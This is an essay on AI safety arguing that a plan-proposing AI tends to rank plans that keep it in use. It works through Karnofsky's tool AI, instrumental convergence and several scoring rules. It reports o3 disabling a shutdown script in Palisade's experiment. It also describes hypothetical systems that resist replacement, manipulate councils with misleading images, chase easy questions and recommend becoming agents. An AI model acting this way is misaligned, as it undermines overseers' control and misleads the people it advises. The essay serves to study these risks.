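# Why an AI that proposes plans would favour plans that keep it in use

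## What is a plan-proposing AI, and what is claimed about it?

A plan-proposing AI is a system that searches for plans, shows the best ones to people and takes no other action. For example, a town council might ask one how to lose less water from its pipes. The system would list options with a forecast for each, and the council would pick one or ignore them all. Writers on AI safety are interested in such designs because most of the dangers they foresee in a very capable machine come from what it might do, and this kind only puts text on a screen.

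In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, argued that a plan-proposing AI has a built-in bias towards plans that keep it in use. A plan often goes better if people can ask the AI for more advice while carrying it out. An AI that ranks plans by how well they turn out will therefore tend to rank such plans highly, and people who follow its rankings will go on using it. Armstrong's argument does not assume that the AI wants anything.

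### Tools, agents and oracles

The argument grew out of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Holden Karnofsky explained in May 2012 why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then helped to run, would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a small organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI. As Karnofsky understood it, the institute expected a future machine, far more intelligent than people, to have a utility function (a rule that gives every possible outcome a number) and to reshape the world to raise that number. The institute therefore wanted to work out in advance which utility functions would be acceptable to people. Karnofsky replied that hardly any existing software works this way, and he saw no reason why more intelligent software would have to.

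Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he can. The program compares several routes, scores each on things like distance and likely traffic, and draws the best one on a map. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky saw no reason why the program would trick anybody, because it has no quantity of its own to maximise. He called this kind of software a tool, and proposed that a machine with general, superhuman intelligence could be one too.

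Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions to a machine. Both begin by working out which action, A, would score highest on some measure, P, given a fixed body of data, D. A tool AI then presents that calculation in a form the user can follow, including what A is, what intermediate outcomes it would probably cause, and which other actions also score well. An agent instead carries out A. If programmers can separate the first step from the second, they can choose which second step to attach, and Karnofsky thought that most modern software allows this. IBM's Watson, for instance, gave its own answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each and let someone else answer.

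He had already answered the objection that scoring options well may require new data, and that collecting data is itself a way of acting on the world. He said the tool takes its data, D, as given. If more data would help, the tool reports this and explains how to collect it, and people decide whether to do so.

The third term, oracle, causes more confusion than the other two. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. Karnofsky insisted that his tool was not an oracle. The oracles he had read about were either hostile machines that people hoped to keep locked in a box, or machines with a utility function carefully built to make them answer helpfully, and his tool had no utility function. Yet a year earlier, in emails with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the institute, he had described the same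 design as "a form of Oracle" (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011).

The two usages are compatible because "oracle" describes the channel through which a system affects the world, while "tool" describes how it works internally. If systems are classified by that channel, a tool AI is an oracle whose answers are plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom allowed for this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an oracle may or may not be a "non-agentlike" tool, according to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014).

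### Karnofsky's program

Karnofsky had also written the design out as a short program, in an email to Tallinn of 18 May 2011. In plainer notation it looks like this:

```
rule = what the user is asking for, as a way of scoring outcomes
for each possible action:
    outcome = predict(action, data)
    score   = rule(outcome)
    if score beats the best so far, remember this action
report the remembered action to the user
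```

For the council with leaking pipes, the first line turns the request into a scoring rule, perhaps litres saved per pound spent. The loop then goes through the council's possible actions, such as replacing every main above a certain age, lowering the pressure at night, or sending out inspectors with listening equipment. It predicts the result of each action, scores that prediction, and keeps the best action so far. When the list runs out, the last line shows the council the action with the highest score.

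Karnofsky told Tallinn that the first line needs only human-level skill at understanding what a speaker wants, and that the data and the list of actions stay fixed. The reporting step breaks the chosen action into its components and displays predictions for different times and under different assumptions, as a route map does. He thought only the prediction step had to go beyond what people and computers could already do. Tallinn answered that this was the step that worried him.

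Tallinn also asked whether it would be trivial to turn this program into an agent by wrapping it in an outer loop that uses the predictor to pursue a goal of its own. Karnofsky conceded that it probably would be, though not definitely. He called the design enormously dangerous even without such a loop, because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He was worried about greedy or malicious users, and expected the program to be safe with well-meaning users who accepted checks on themselves.

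Others thought he had oversimplified how the machine would work internally. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied in June 2012 that tool AI has many of the same specification and safety problems as an agent, as LessWrong's *Tool AI* page notes. Yudkowsky had particular doubts about the reporting step and about what human approval of a plan achieves.

The line that begins the loop is the one that matters for Armstrong's claim. The loop ranges over things that people could do, including running the program again next spring, even though nothing in the program refers to the program itself. It has no variable for its own future, and its scoring rule has no term for whether anybody runs it again.

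### Armstrong's claim

Armstrong (2012) responded within days in *Tools versus agents*, which assumes that the AI is superintelligent and has no objectives beyond those that people give it. Much of the post deals with other worries. An AI asked to prevent human suffering might list a great many ways of killing everyone before it reached a cure for disease, and people would depend on the AI's own summaries to tell the plans apart. The claim about continued use takes up only a couple of sentences late in the post.

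Armstrong argued that a planner draws on everything its users have available, including a superintelligent AI. He returned to this idea in 2014, in *Tools want to become agents*. The most dramatic plans would use the AI by having people build a new agent, or by getting the tool released from its restrictions. Even if the designers ruled those plans out, Armstrong held, any plan would still work better with the AI overseeing it, so the AI would give higher ratings to plans that bring people back to it constantly for more feedback. He wrote that "The AI may have no preferences, but its plans will have preferences", which he described in the same sentence as preferences for people to use the AI later in particular ways.

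Armstrong is describing a pattern in how plans score, not a literal preference held by the plans. Those that involve consulting the AI again will rank higher than otherwise similar plans that do not.

Karnofsky's own example, Google Maps, shows how that can happen and why nobody notices it in a route planner. Someone going to the airport could print the directions and leave, or take the phone and ask again if a road is closed. The second plan will get them there sooner on average, so a system that scored both would rank it first, even without any goal of being used again. Google Maps never makes that comparison because it chooses only among roads, and consulting it again is not among its options. A general-purpose planner would not have that limit. It would be strange if a planner that advised a hospital could recommend hiring consultants but not consulting the planner again.

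Karnofsky's proposal already contained something close to Armstrong's effect. When his tool lacks the data to answer well, it suggests how to collect more. People who took the suggestion would presumably then run the tool again on the larger data set. Karnofsky offered this as a safety feature, and it may well be one, but it is also a top-ranked output that gives people a task and leads them to use the tool again.

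Armstrong did not derive his claim, and it is too broad as worded because it covers "any" plan. Supervision by a superintelligence would improve instructions for boiling an egg too little, if at all, to be worth asking for. He also assumed a machine far beyond any that existed, and one of the first commenters under *Tools versus agents* objected that Karnofsky had been picturing something more transparent and much less powerful. Another commenter accused Armstrong of ascribing intentions to an opaque machine. That charge may apply to other parts of the post, which describe a tool AI "driven to trick us", but it does not apply to this claim, because the effect needs no intentions.

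At the end of the post, Armstrong compared designs. He judged a tool AI slightly safer than an unconfined agent, though "not by much", and thought an oracle was the more sensible option for anyone who could not first solve the whole problem of giving an AI the right goals. He did not say why. Readers immediately objected that a tool that proposes plans is already an oracle, which is correct if an oracle is defined by its channel. His preference makes more sense if he had narrower questions in mind, such as whether an alloy will crack at a given temperature. The answer to that question does not list things to do next, so it has no place for a step such as "come back and ask again".

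### How this differs from self-preservation

An older and much better-known argument for expecting an AI to keep itself in use concerns agents. Omohundro (2008) began with a chess-playing robot and argued that even this would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, reasoned that the robot plays no more chess if someone turns it off or destroys it, so it will place a very low value on any action that lets this happen and will act strongly to prevent it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a single line and reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. Scientific American has a version in which a robot sent to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it cannot fetch anything once it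 is switched off.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) presents the argument in general form. Suppose an agent has a final goal, meaning something it pursues for its own sake, and the goal extends some way into the future. In many scenarios the agent can make success more likely if it is still around to act later, so it has an instrumental reason to survive. Bostrom stressed that this holds even for agents that were not designed to value their own survival for its own sake. He repeated the argument in *Superintelligence*.

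None of these arguments assumes that the AI has a survival instinct, and Armstrong's does not assume that it has a goal either. In Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument, the agent is trying to bring something about, and it guards its off switch because being off would get in the way. Karnofsky had objected to the premise that the AI has a goal. He pointed out that Omohundro's paper defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world, so its conclusions apply only to systems of that kind. This is a good objection, because a tool AI as Karnofsky describes it has no goal that outlasts the question it is answering, and no means of guarding a switch.

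The objection does not refute Armstrong's claim, because the claim rests on much weaker assumptions. It requires that the system compares plans by their predicted results, that a plan can include asking the system again, and that asking again improves the results. A program with no goals of its own can meet these conditions.

The two arguments also predict different behaviour. The chess robot should resist being unplugged, whereas a plan-proposing AI will not resist being switched off. But the plan it has already displayed may include running the system again after the first winter, and perhaps setting aside money to keep it available until then. If the council follows the plan, the system stays in use because people chose to act on its recommendation. A test for resistance to shutdown would not detect this, and a working off switch would not prevent it.

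### Advisers that are also agents

Karnofsky pictured designers deciding whether the AI's second step would be to display a plan or execute it. By 2026 the user often makes that decision. The same language model that drafts a marketing plan in a chat window can also carry it out once someone gives it access to files, email and a programming environment.

Researchers have tested models mostly in the second role. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, reviews experiments that apply Omohundro's and Bostrom's reasoning to real systems. In a 2025 experiment, the research group Palisade gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was explicitly instructed to allow it.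 Chin cautions that researchers built these scenarios to provoke rare behaviour, and that the results do not show a survival drive like an animal's. The results are also limited as evidence about Armstrong's claim, because a model that tampers with a script is acting to stay on, whereas his claim is about the advice a model gives when nobody is threatening to turn it off.

Still, an agent also has to settle on a plan before it acts, so a tilt in how a model compares plans could affect both roles. A coding agent might leave a stage that needs another session instead of finishing the job, and an assistant might recommend daily conversations with itself to someone who could learn Spanish about as well from a textbook. One cannot infer from Karnofsky's program whether today's models have this tilt, because a language model does not run his loop. It writes a plan piece by piece, in ways shaped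 by its training, and may or may not do anything internally that amounts to comparing plans by their predicted results.

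## Why would a plan score higher if the AI stays involved?

Armstrong claims both that plans turn out better when people can see how the early steps went before they settle the later ones, and that the AI is the best available judge of what to do next. Decision theorists proved a version of the first part long ago, under conditions that matter here. Whether the second is true depends on who else people could ask.

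### Why feedback is worth having

The philosopher Pruss (2026) gives a very simple case. Somebody has tossed a coin, and a gambler may bet on either heads or tails, with a dollar paid for a correct bet. Without looking at the coin, the gambler can expect 50 cents from either bet. After looking, the gambler picks the winning bet and collects the dollar.

The same reasoning covers any decision where looking is free. Write *a* for an action, *o* for what an observation might show, and *U* for how well things turn out. E(U | a) is the average outcome of taking action *a*, and E(U | a, o) is the average outcome of *a* in the cases where the observation shows *o*. Then:

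```
average over o of [ max over a of E(U | a, o) ]   ≥   max over a of E(U | a)
```

The right-hand side is the score of the best action chosen without the observation. The left-hand side is the score of waiting for the observation and then doing whatever looks best, averaged over everything the observation might show. The left can never be smaller, because someone who looks first can still take the action that was best without looking, and would then do exactly as well as someone who never looked. They will choose differently only when the observation makes another action look better. So the two sides are equal if no possible observation would change the decision, and otherwise the left is larger.

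*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the history of this result. It is usually named after I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Frank Ramsey had already reached it in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson anticipated it in a 1931 paper that later writers overlooked. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) expressed the gap between the two sides as the most a decision-maker should pay to see the observation before choosing.

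A fixed plan settles every step at the start, so it can do no better than the right-hand side. A feedback plan leaves later steps open until people have seen how the earlier ones went, and it achieves the left-hand side at every step where that happens. A system that ranks plans by their predicted results will therefore rank the best feedback plan at least as high as the best fixed plan, as long as the conditions hold. The difference should be largest where people know least at the start. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong named plans that involve research and experiments as work where an agent would be much more useful than a tool. Nobody can write out such plans in full beforehand, because later experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

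### When feedback does not help

Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the general conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that looking changes nothing except what the decision-maker knows. In another of Pruss's cases, the observation consists of starting a car, which burns some of the petrol and so makes one of the bets on offer less favourable. The gambler might therefore do better not to check. Consulting an adviser can make things worse in similar ways. A council might crack a pipe while digging trial holes to inspect it, and if it waits two days for advice, it loses two more days of water.

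Sticking to a plan can also have value in itself. If the council publishes the order in which it will dig up streets but reconsiders it after each one, it can expect a crowd of residents lobbying for changes at every meeting. They would have no reason to lobby if the council never revisited the order. The option to revise the plan therefore makes it worse, even though the council could in principle ignore the crowd.

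Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, a paper about which choices a superintelligent agent would tend to make, gives a stranger example. The agent, Sia, wants only paperclips. Yesterday a predictor that never errs gave Sia 100 paperclips if it foresaw that Sia would later hand one back, and otherwise gave nothing. Sia can now give up 90 paperclips to avoid hearing what the prediction was. On one well-known theory of rational choice, Sia would refuse to hand a paperclip back after hearing the prediction, because doing so would no longer be evidence that it had been given the 100. The predictor would have foreseen this, so Sia would end up with nothing. If Sia doesn't hear the prediction, under the same theory it would hand one back and finish with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9, so it chooses to give up the 90. An agent that could bind itself in advance to hand back the paperclip would keep those 90 and finish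 with 99.

Town councils do not face predictors of that sort, but the example shows that the truth of "you can always ignore the observation" depends on the decision-maker as well as the observation. It is false for anyone who knows that they will not ignore it.

This matters a lot when the observation is a piece of advice. A council that knew exactly how far to trust a plastic-pipe salesman could discount his advice by the right amount and be no worse off for listening. But most people who consult an expert simply follow the advice, so consulting helps them only if the adviser is accurate enough and wants the same result they do.

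Both sides of the inequality are averages over the scorer's beliefs, so when the AI that proposes the plans also scores them, the averages are over its own beliefs. The result therefore guarantees only that free feedback looks worthwhile by the AI's own estimates. Those estimates could be wrong, including its estimate of how good its future advice will be.

### A worked example with water mains

Suppose a town repairs its water mains in three stages. At each stage, a crew digs down to the pipe, finds out what is wrong with it, and chooses a repair. The job succeeds only if all three choices are right, and success at one stage doesn't affect the chance of success at the next. The overall chance of success is therefore the chance per stage cubed. The council asks an AI to propose plans, and the AI compares four. All the figures are invented.

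| Plan | Right choice at each stage | All three right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | 0.70 | 0.343 |
| Town engineer decides on the spot | 0.85 | 0.614 |
| Contingency plan | 0.90 | 0.729 |
| Ask the AI each time | 0.95 | 0.857 |

The fixed plan uses the same repair everywhere. If, for example, seven pipes in ten are cracked and the rest are corroded, the crew clamps every pipe and is right seven times in ten. The town engineer looks into the trench and usually recognises corrosion. The contingency plan is a table, drawn up in advance, that lists the repair for each set of symptoms. The council's staff have tested it against records of past repairs. Under the last plan, the crew sends the AI photographs from each trench and waits for an answer.

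The plan that asks the AI ranks first, 0.514 ahead of the fixed plan. Of that lead, 0.271 comes from having a competent person look before choosing, since letting the engineer decide on the spot raises the chance of success from 0.343 to 0.614. The remaining 0.243 comes from the AI being a better judge than the engineer, and only this part gives the council a reason to return to the AI in particular. If the town hired an engineer who was right 95 times in 100, this part would disappear. The AI's ranking would then no longer favour its own use, although it would still favour plans with feedback.

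Armstrong's claim is therefore about how much better the AI is than the next best adviser. That gap should grow as AI improves. If the AI were right 99 times in 100, asking it would succeed with a probability of 0.970, and its advantage over the original engineer would rise from 0.243 to 0.356. The value of having the engineer look would not change. Longer jobs also widen the gap at first, because small differences at each stage compound. Over ten stages, the probability of success is about 0.60 for asking the AI, 0.35 for the contingency plan, 0.20 for the engineer and 0.03 for the fixed plan.

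The contingency plan needs no further contact with the AI, yet it captures 0.386 of the 0.514 lead, or about three quarters. Coming back to the AI adds the other 0.128. The AI would be right to report that gain, but it is small enough for ordinary drawbacks to cancel. If waiting for answers kept three streets closed for an extra week, a council might sensibly prefer the contingency plan. The AI will take the delay into account only if its scoring rule includes it.

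Suppose the AI overrates itself. It expects to be right 95 times in 100, but the photographs are muddy and it is right only 88 times in 100. The plan that asks it each time then has a 0.681 chance of success, but the AI forecasts 0.857, because its error of 0.07 per stage grows to 0.176 over the whole job. It therefore ranks this plan above the contingency plan, which has a 0.729 chance. The council follows the ranking and lowers its chance of success by nearly five percentage points.

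The town would have trouble noticing. At a true accuracy of 0.88, the plan still works about two times in three, and when it works, the council sees three correct answers in a row and has good reason to ask again. The council could not tell 0.88 from 0.95 after a single job. It would need to compare records from many trenches with the table's recommendations.

The AI makes this mistake when it overrates its own future advice relative to the alternatives. Overestimating every plan's accuracy by the same amount would not change their order. An AI that underrated its future advice would make the opposite mistake and recommend that the council use the table even when asking again was better. The mathematics does not determine which error is more likely, so that is a question for experiments.

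### What else a plan can ask for

Asking again is the mildest way for a plan to use the AI. Armstrong's 2014 post *Tools want to become agents*, which grew out of a discussion with Daniel Dewey, describes a much more extreme way. It starts with a tool AI that must find the best plan for some goal using its controllers' resources, such as energy, money and social power. A good plan uses those resources efficiently, and they include the AI itself, which is clever, may be able to improve itself, and can do things their other resources can't. Armstrong therefore argued that for almost any goal, the best plan would be "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that the smarter the AI, the better this plan would be.

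He added that this need not be explicit in the plan. The plan might be a long list of steps that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or it might have people copy the AI's software into a different design. It might also have people consult the AI often and always do what it recommends, which Armstrong called an indirect way of making it into an agent. On this view, a council that telephones the AI at every trench and always obeys has given it most of what an agent has, because the crew carries out its decisions.

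In the water mains example, consulting the AI three times is one option between these extremes. The council could also leave the AI running between stages, connected to pressure gauges, so that it can raise the alarm when a joint starts to fail. It could rent more computing power for the AI. If that raised the AI's accuracy from 0.95 to 0.97, the chance of success would rise from 0.857 to 0.913, and a scoring rule that ignored the rent would rank that plan higher. Finally, the council could give the AI control of the valves and the repair budget, so that it no longer had to wait for the crew to send photographs or for councillors to meet.

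The same comparison of predicted results could favour each of these, but the case weakens from one to the next. For the AI to recommend consultation, its advice only has to be better than the alternatives, whereas to recommend becoming an agent, acting directly has to beat giving advice that people then carry out. Direct action mostly offers speed and fewer misunderstandings. It also removes the council's chance to catch a mistake, which the AI will count as a loss only if it predicts mistakes or its scoring rule includes the council's control. If the rule counts only litres saved and the AI expects to make few mistakes, keeping the council in control adds almost nothing to a plan's score.

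Armstrong did not derive his claim about "almost any goal". When a commenter pressed him, he replied that he could set up a toy case in which a tool's top plan was to turn itself into an agent. He said the main question was how far the toy case applied to the real world, and that answering it would be a much longer project.

Another commenter under the same post, warning about self-modification, described a machine that gets rid of part of itself. The machine has one module for type A problems and another for type B. Its owner asks it to solve a type A problem as cheaply as possible, so it sells the idle type B module on eBay and counts the proceeds towards the cost of the job. A planner that cared about its own survival would not do that, but one that scores plans for the task it has been given might well. For the same reason, it might recommend that the town scrap the AI's own server after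 the last trench and spend the money on pipe. Such a planner favours using the AI only while the plan has work for it. Any reward the system might get for being asked again would be a separate incentive with different effects.

### A script that calls the model

The blogger Veedrac wrote the 2022 story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* to show how a similar recommendation could come from a language model far less sophisticated than Armstrong's planner. The model was trained to predict text and then tuned to be helpful. It has no memory between questions, does not try to get better at anything, and cannot think coherently for longer than the equivalent of about ten human seconds.

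The user needs a lot of paperclips by tomorrow and asks for the best way to get them. The model suggests buying them online and names two shops. The user asks for a better way, and the model replies with a short program. When someone runs it, the program prompts the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips. For each idea, it prompts the model again for code to carry out the idea, then runs that code.

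The user reads the program, sees roughly what it would do, and decides not to run it. Veedrac's explanation of why the model wrote the program doesn't assume any hidden motive. The prompt had described a conversation with a smart and helpful language model. Such models can write simple programs, and a person with access to one could use it to try many ideas at once. The model put those facts together because it had become good at producing effective answers. It had no information about the command for running itself, so it made up a plausible name.

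In the story's alternative ending, someone runs the program. It might crash or place a few unwanted orders. Or one of the copies might notice that the others are badly coordinated and write a better version of the program, which then spreads to every computer it can reach and pursues paperclips without limit. This last outcome is much more speculative than the rest, and it requires the generated code to be far more robust than the story gives any reason to expect. The opening scene does not depend on it. In that scene, a system with no goals recommends a plan in which the user calls it many more times, because that seemed a good way to get paperclips.

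Near the end, the user tells the model that it may not call itself, and the model immediately suggests getting a different model and giving that one a prompt to generate the program. This is the most useful part for Armstrong's claim because it shows that the model was recommending the use of a capable model, and any good enough substitute would do. In the water mains example, the model likewise favours whoever is right 95 times in 100, and it names itself only because it is the one available.

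The story is fiction, so it cannot show that real models behave this way. But by 2026 people routinely use programs like the one it describes, which call a language model repeatedly, run the code it writes, and start more copies of it to work on parts of a job. A model that recommends such a program may simply be giving good advice. That makes a bias toward plans that keep the model in use harder to detect than it would have been in 2022, when most users would have stopped to read a program that called the model that wrote it.

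### Telling the system to stop

An obvious reply is that people can put a limit in the request. One commenter under *Tools want to become agents* argued that a tool told to do something finite "and stop", such as making a million paperclips, will not create or become an agent that keeps pursuing the goal, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The commenter added that Google Maps does not give people the route to Timbuktu when they ask for the way to Tunbridge Wells.

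Armstrong answered that an instruction to stop applies to the system's own running, not to the content of its plan. A tool can suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan can still be one that turns the tool into an agent. He wrote that stopping the current algorithm is different from making sure that the hardware and software have as little effect as possible in future. Specifying that second condition properly would solve the problem, but that was the hard part.

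He is right if "stop" applies to the program, because in Karnofsky's design the program always stops after its report, and the report can contain anything that scores well. The commenter has a better point if "and stop" is part of the goal by which the system scores plans. The council might ask for a plan under which the three repairs finish by June and all work then ends. A plan that gave an agent permanent control of the valves, or included a contract to keep the AI running for years, would violate that goal. But a plan to consult the AI at each of the three trenches would satisfy it, since the consultations would also end by June. A time limit therefore rules out the more alarming forms of the preference but not the mild one. To exclude that as well, the council would have to say that the plan may not rely on the AI, or lower the plan's score for each consultation.

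### Does the same hold for most goals?

A more fundamental objection is that this whole style of argument may be unsound. Bostrom had argued that agents with almost any final goal would find it useful to survive, protect their goals, improve their thinking, develop technology and acquire resources. Gallow tested this claim with decision theory. Instead of choosing a goal for his hypothetical AI, Sia, he treated its desires as a random draw from all possible desires, with no bias towards any outcome, and asked whether Sia would still be more likely to make some choices than others.

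In a single decision between two options, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one option as the other, however the decision is set up. For any goal that makes resources attractive, there is an equally likely one that makes them unattractive or makes the time spent getting them undesirable. With three or more options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow found that Sia would lean towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that open up more choices later. He found no general lean towards survival, better thinking, technology or resources.

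The tendency to favour more choices is the one most similar to the value of feedback. Gallow illustrates it with a game that offers a different prize each day. Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait. Suppose there are five prizes and Sia must take the last one if it is still playing. Taking the first prize is best only if Sia likes it more than each of the other four, and if its desires are random, the chance of that is one in five. So there is an 80 percent chance that Sia will wait on the first day, even though it has no desire to wait for its own sake. As with the inequality, the best of several options is likely to beat any one of them picked in advance.

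Gallow then shows that this does not amount to self-preservation. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most possible plans begin with a round of roulette, because only one begins with the safe option. If Sia is equally likely to adopt any of the plans, it will probably play roulette.

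This result counts against expecting every superintelligence to protect itself regardless of its goals. It counts much less against Armstrong's claim, which concerns an AI with a specific task rather than a randomly chosen goal. The council wants working pipes, so the plans can be compared directly on that goal, even if another goal, such as leaving every pipe undisturbed, would reverse their ranking. Gallow grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want something picked at random, but sets the point aside for the sake of argument.

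Gallow's distinction between what would be useful to have and what it would be rational to pursue does apply here. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he does not try to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, Sia might want only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, in which case any time it spent improving its own mind would delay the delivery. In his posts, Armstrong moves quickly from the fact that a superintelligent adviser would be useful to the conclusion that the best plans will use it. But using the adviser also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes, and for many everyday tasks these will determine whether the best plan includes it.

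Later work has taken a similar approach to Gallow's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defines a convergent goal as a ranking of the situations that an agent's choices could lead to, and distinguishes several strengths of convergence. In a strict version, an agent with a randomly generated goal is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation, while in an absolute version it is almost certain to. People who argue informally for convergence seldom make clear which of these very different predictions they mean. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) agrees with Gallow that arguments for power-seeking need more substantive assumptions about what artificial agents are like and what they want, and adds that technical assumptions about how the systems are built may play a major role. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute even the claim that agents lean towards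 keeping their desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. A plan-proposing AI does not need to preserve its goals, because the user gives it its task each time.

Armstrong's claim supplies the kind of assumptions these authors ask for, because it specifies a task, a set of plans and a group of possible advisers. Gallow's lean towards open choices would by itself give the council a reason to have somebody inspect each trench before choosing a repair, but the engineer could do that. The ranking tips towards the AI because the AI is supposed to be right 95 times in 100 and the engineer 85, and the council has only the AI's word for the 95.

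## Does it matter what the system is scored on?

The planner in the water-mains example recommends calling itself only when the call helps the repair. But designers could score a system in other ways, some of which would give it a higher score for being used again later. People arguing about plan-proposing AI often switch from one scoring rule to another without saying so.

### Reporting the best plans or choosing the best output

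In an early dispute about this in the comments under *Tools versus agents*, one commenter treated a tool AI as an oracle that answers with plans, and pointed out that the effect of showing people a plan depends mostly on how they judge it. Such a system might produce misleading, seductive plans. It might also reject the plan "kill all humans", because the operators would refuse to carry it out and the plan would achieve nothing.

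Another commenter disagreed, saying that the tool does not choose its output to raise P, Karnofsky's measure for ranking actions, and is only "correctly reporting the plans that give the highest values for P". The reply was that this depends on what P measures. If P includes the operators' response to seeing the plan, the effects of showing it count towards its score, even if the output is called a report. If P leaves their response out, showing the plan doesn't affect its score, but it may be harder to say what makes a plan good.

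Karnofsky's program leaves the response out. It predicts the result of an action, never the result of displaying that action on a screen. This is plan-quality scoring. Write *p* for a plan and *U*, as before, for how well things turn out:

```
score(p) = E(U | people follow p)
```

The system can raise this number only by changing the plan, for instance by adding a useful consultation. A flattering covering note does not raise it, because the formula already assumes that people follow the plan. Any preference for using the AI later is therefore in the plan itself, where a reader can find it.

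In his post, Armstrong switches between the two readings. He imagined a plan that begins by telling people to kill Abdul, then Beatrice, then Claude. He argued that a tool AI could not propose it, because people would grow suspicious after the first two murders and stop, and the plan would fail. That is true only if the score allows for people stopping. Under plan-quality scoring, the plan is scored as if people follow it to the end, so it keeps its high score and appears on the list.

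### When the reader's reaction counts

Effect scoring rates an answer by what happens once people have read it. Let *a* be the whole answer, including its wording, and let *r* be anything people might do in response, such as adopting the plan, ignoring it or giving up halfway:

```
score(a) = E(U | people read a)
         = sum over r of [ P(r | a) × E(U | a, r) ]
```

Suppose, using invented figures, that a council could replace a leaking main, which would stop the leak with probability 0.80, or patch it, which would stop the leak with probability 0.70. If it does neither, the leak stops by itself with probability 0.20. Replacement is expensive, so the council would accept advice to replace the main only half the time, but would accept advice to patch it nine times in ten. Plan-quality scoring ranks replacement first, 0.80 to 0.70. Effect scoring ranks patching first, because replacement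 scores 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.50 and patching scores 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.65.

An adviser who knows what a client will accept is more useful than one who doesn't, so this looks like an improvement so far. But the system can also change the wording. If it opens the case for replacement with a picture of a flooded school, and the chance of acceptance rises to 0.95, replacement scores 0.77 and wins. The picture adds 0.27 to the score, nearly three times the difference in quality between the two plans, even if the school is on a hill and could never flood.

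Effect scoring gives the AI a second reason to favour plans that bring people back. Say that three in ten councils that begin the replacement would abandon it when the bills arrive, and that a monthly call with the AI would cut this to one in ten. The calls contain no engineering advice, but by keeping the council committed they raise the plan's chance of working by 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12. Plan-quality scoring gives the calls no value, because its formula assumes that nobody quits. There may be nothing wrong with such calls, and a good physiotherapist does much the same. But effect scoring gives the same credit for keeping a council committed to a plan that the council has good reason to abandon, as long as the AI's own forecast still favours the plan.

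A commenter under *Tools versus agents* suggested a rule that falls in between, using the example of a sturdy bridge. The AI would list plans that would each lead the operators to build the bridge successfully if they saw the list and selected that plan. This removes the reward for talking people into a plan, because each plan is scored as if it had already been selected. It keeps the reward for holding them to the plan afterwards, so the monthly calls would still raise a plan's score.

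Effect scoring could instead penalise plans that mention further consultations, because a council that dislikes depending on outside advisers might reject them. It would also favour leaving the consultations out of the written plan if the AI predicted that the council would get into difficulty and come back anyway. The plan may then contain no step to consult the AI again, which a reader could look for under plan-quality scoring.

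### When being asked again earns reward

Both of those rules score one answer by how well the council's task goes. Cumulative reward adds up the system's own reward over many questions:

```
score(a) = E(R1 + γ·R2 + γ²·R3 + ... | the system now answers a)
```

*R1* is the reward for the present answer, *R2* the reward for the next, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. When γ is 0, only *R1* counts, and the system is called myopic.

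Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the system can give either of two answers. Answer Y settles the matter and is right with probability 0.95. Answer X is right with probability 0.80 and brings *n* further questions on average, each worth 0.9. If later rewards count in full:

```
score(Y) = 0.95
score(X) = 0.80 + 0.9n
```

X wins when 0.9*n* is greater than 0.15, which means *n* must exceed about 0.17. The worse answer therefore needs to bring only slightly more than one extra question for every six times the system gives it. If later rewards count half as much as they do here, the threshold doubles to about 0.33. If only the reward for the present answer counts, Y wins no matter how many extra questions X would bring.

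If one further question followed every time, the system could give a terrible answer and still score higher. An X that was right 6 times in 100 would score 0.96 and beat Y. The council gains nothing from this exchange, and it may ask the further questions only because the first answer failed. Armstrong's planner would never choose such an X over Y.

If the system is scored on the sum of its scores for every answer, it stops adding to that total when it is switched off. If it could otherwise expect to answer 100 more questions and score 0.9 on each, being switched off would make it lose 90 points, far more than it can score on any single answer. Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot then applies to a machine that can only answer questions. If asked whether the town should replace it with something cheaper, the system would score higher by finding reasons to say no.

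A system with cumulative reward also scores higher if people ask it easier questions. A question it gets right 99 times in 100 adds an average of 0.99 to its total, and one it gets right half the time adds 0.5. So it would gain if the council stopped asking why the pressure falls at night and started asking for the diameters of standard pipes. It would gain most from trivial questions that arrive as fast as it can answer them.

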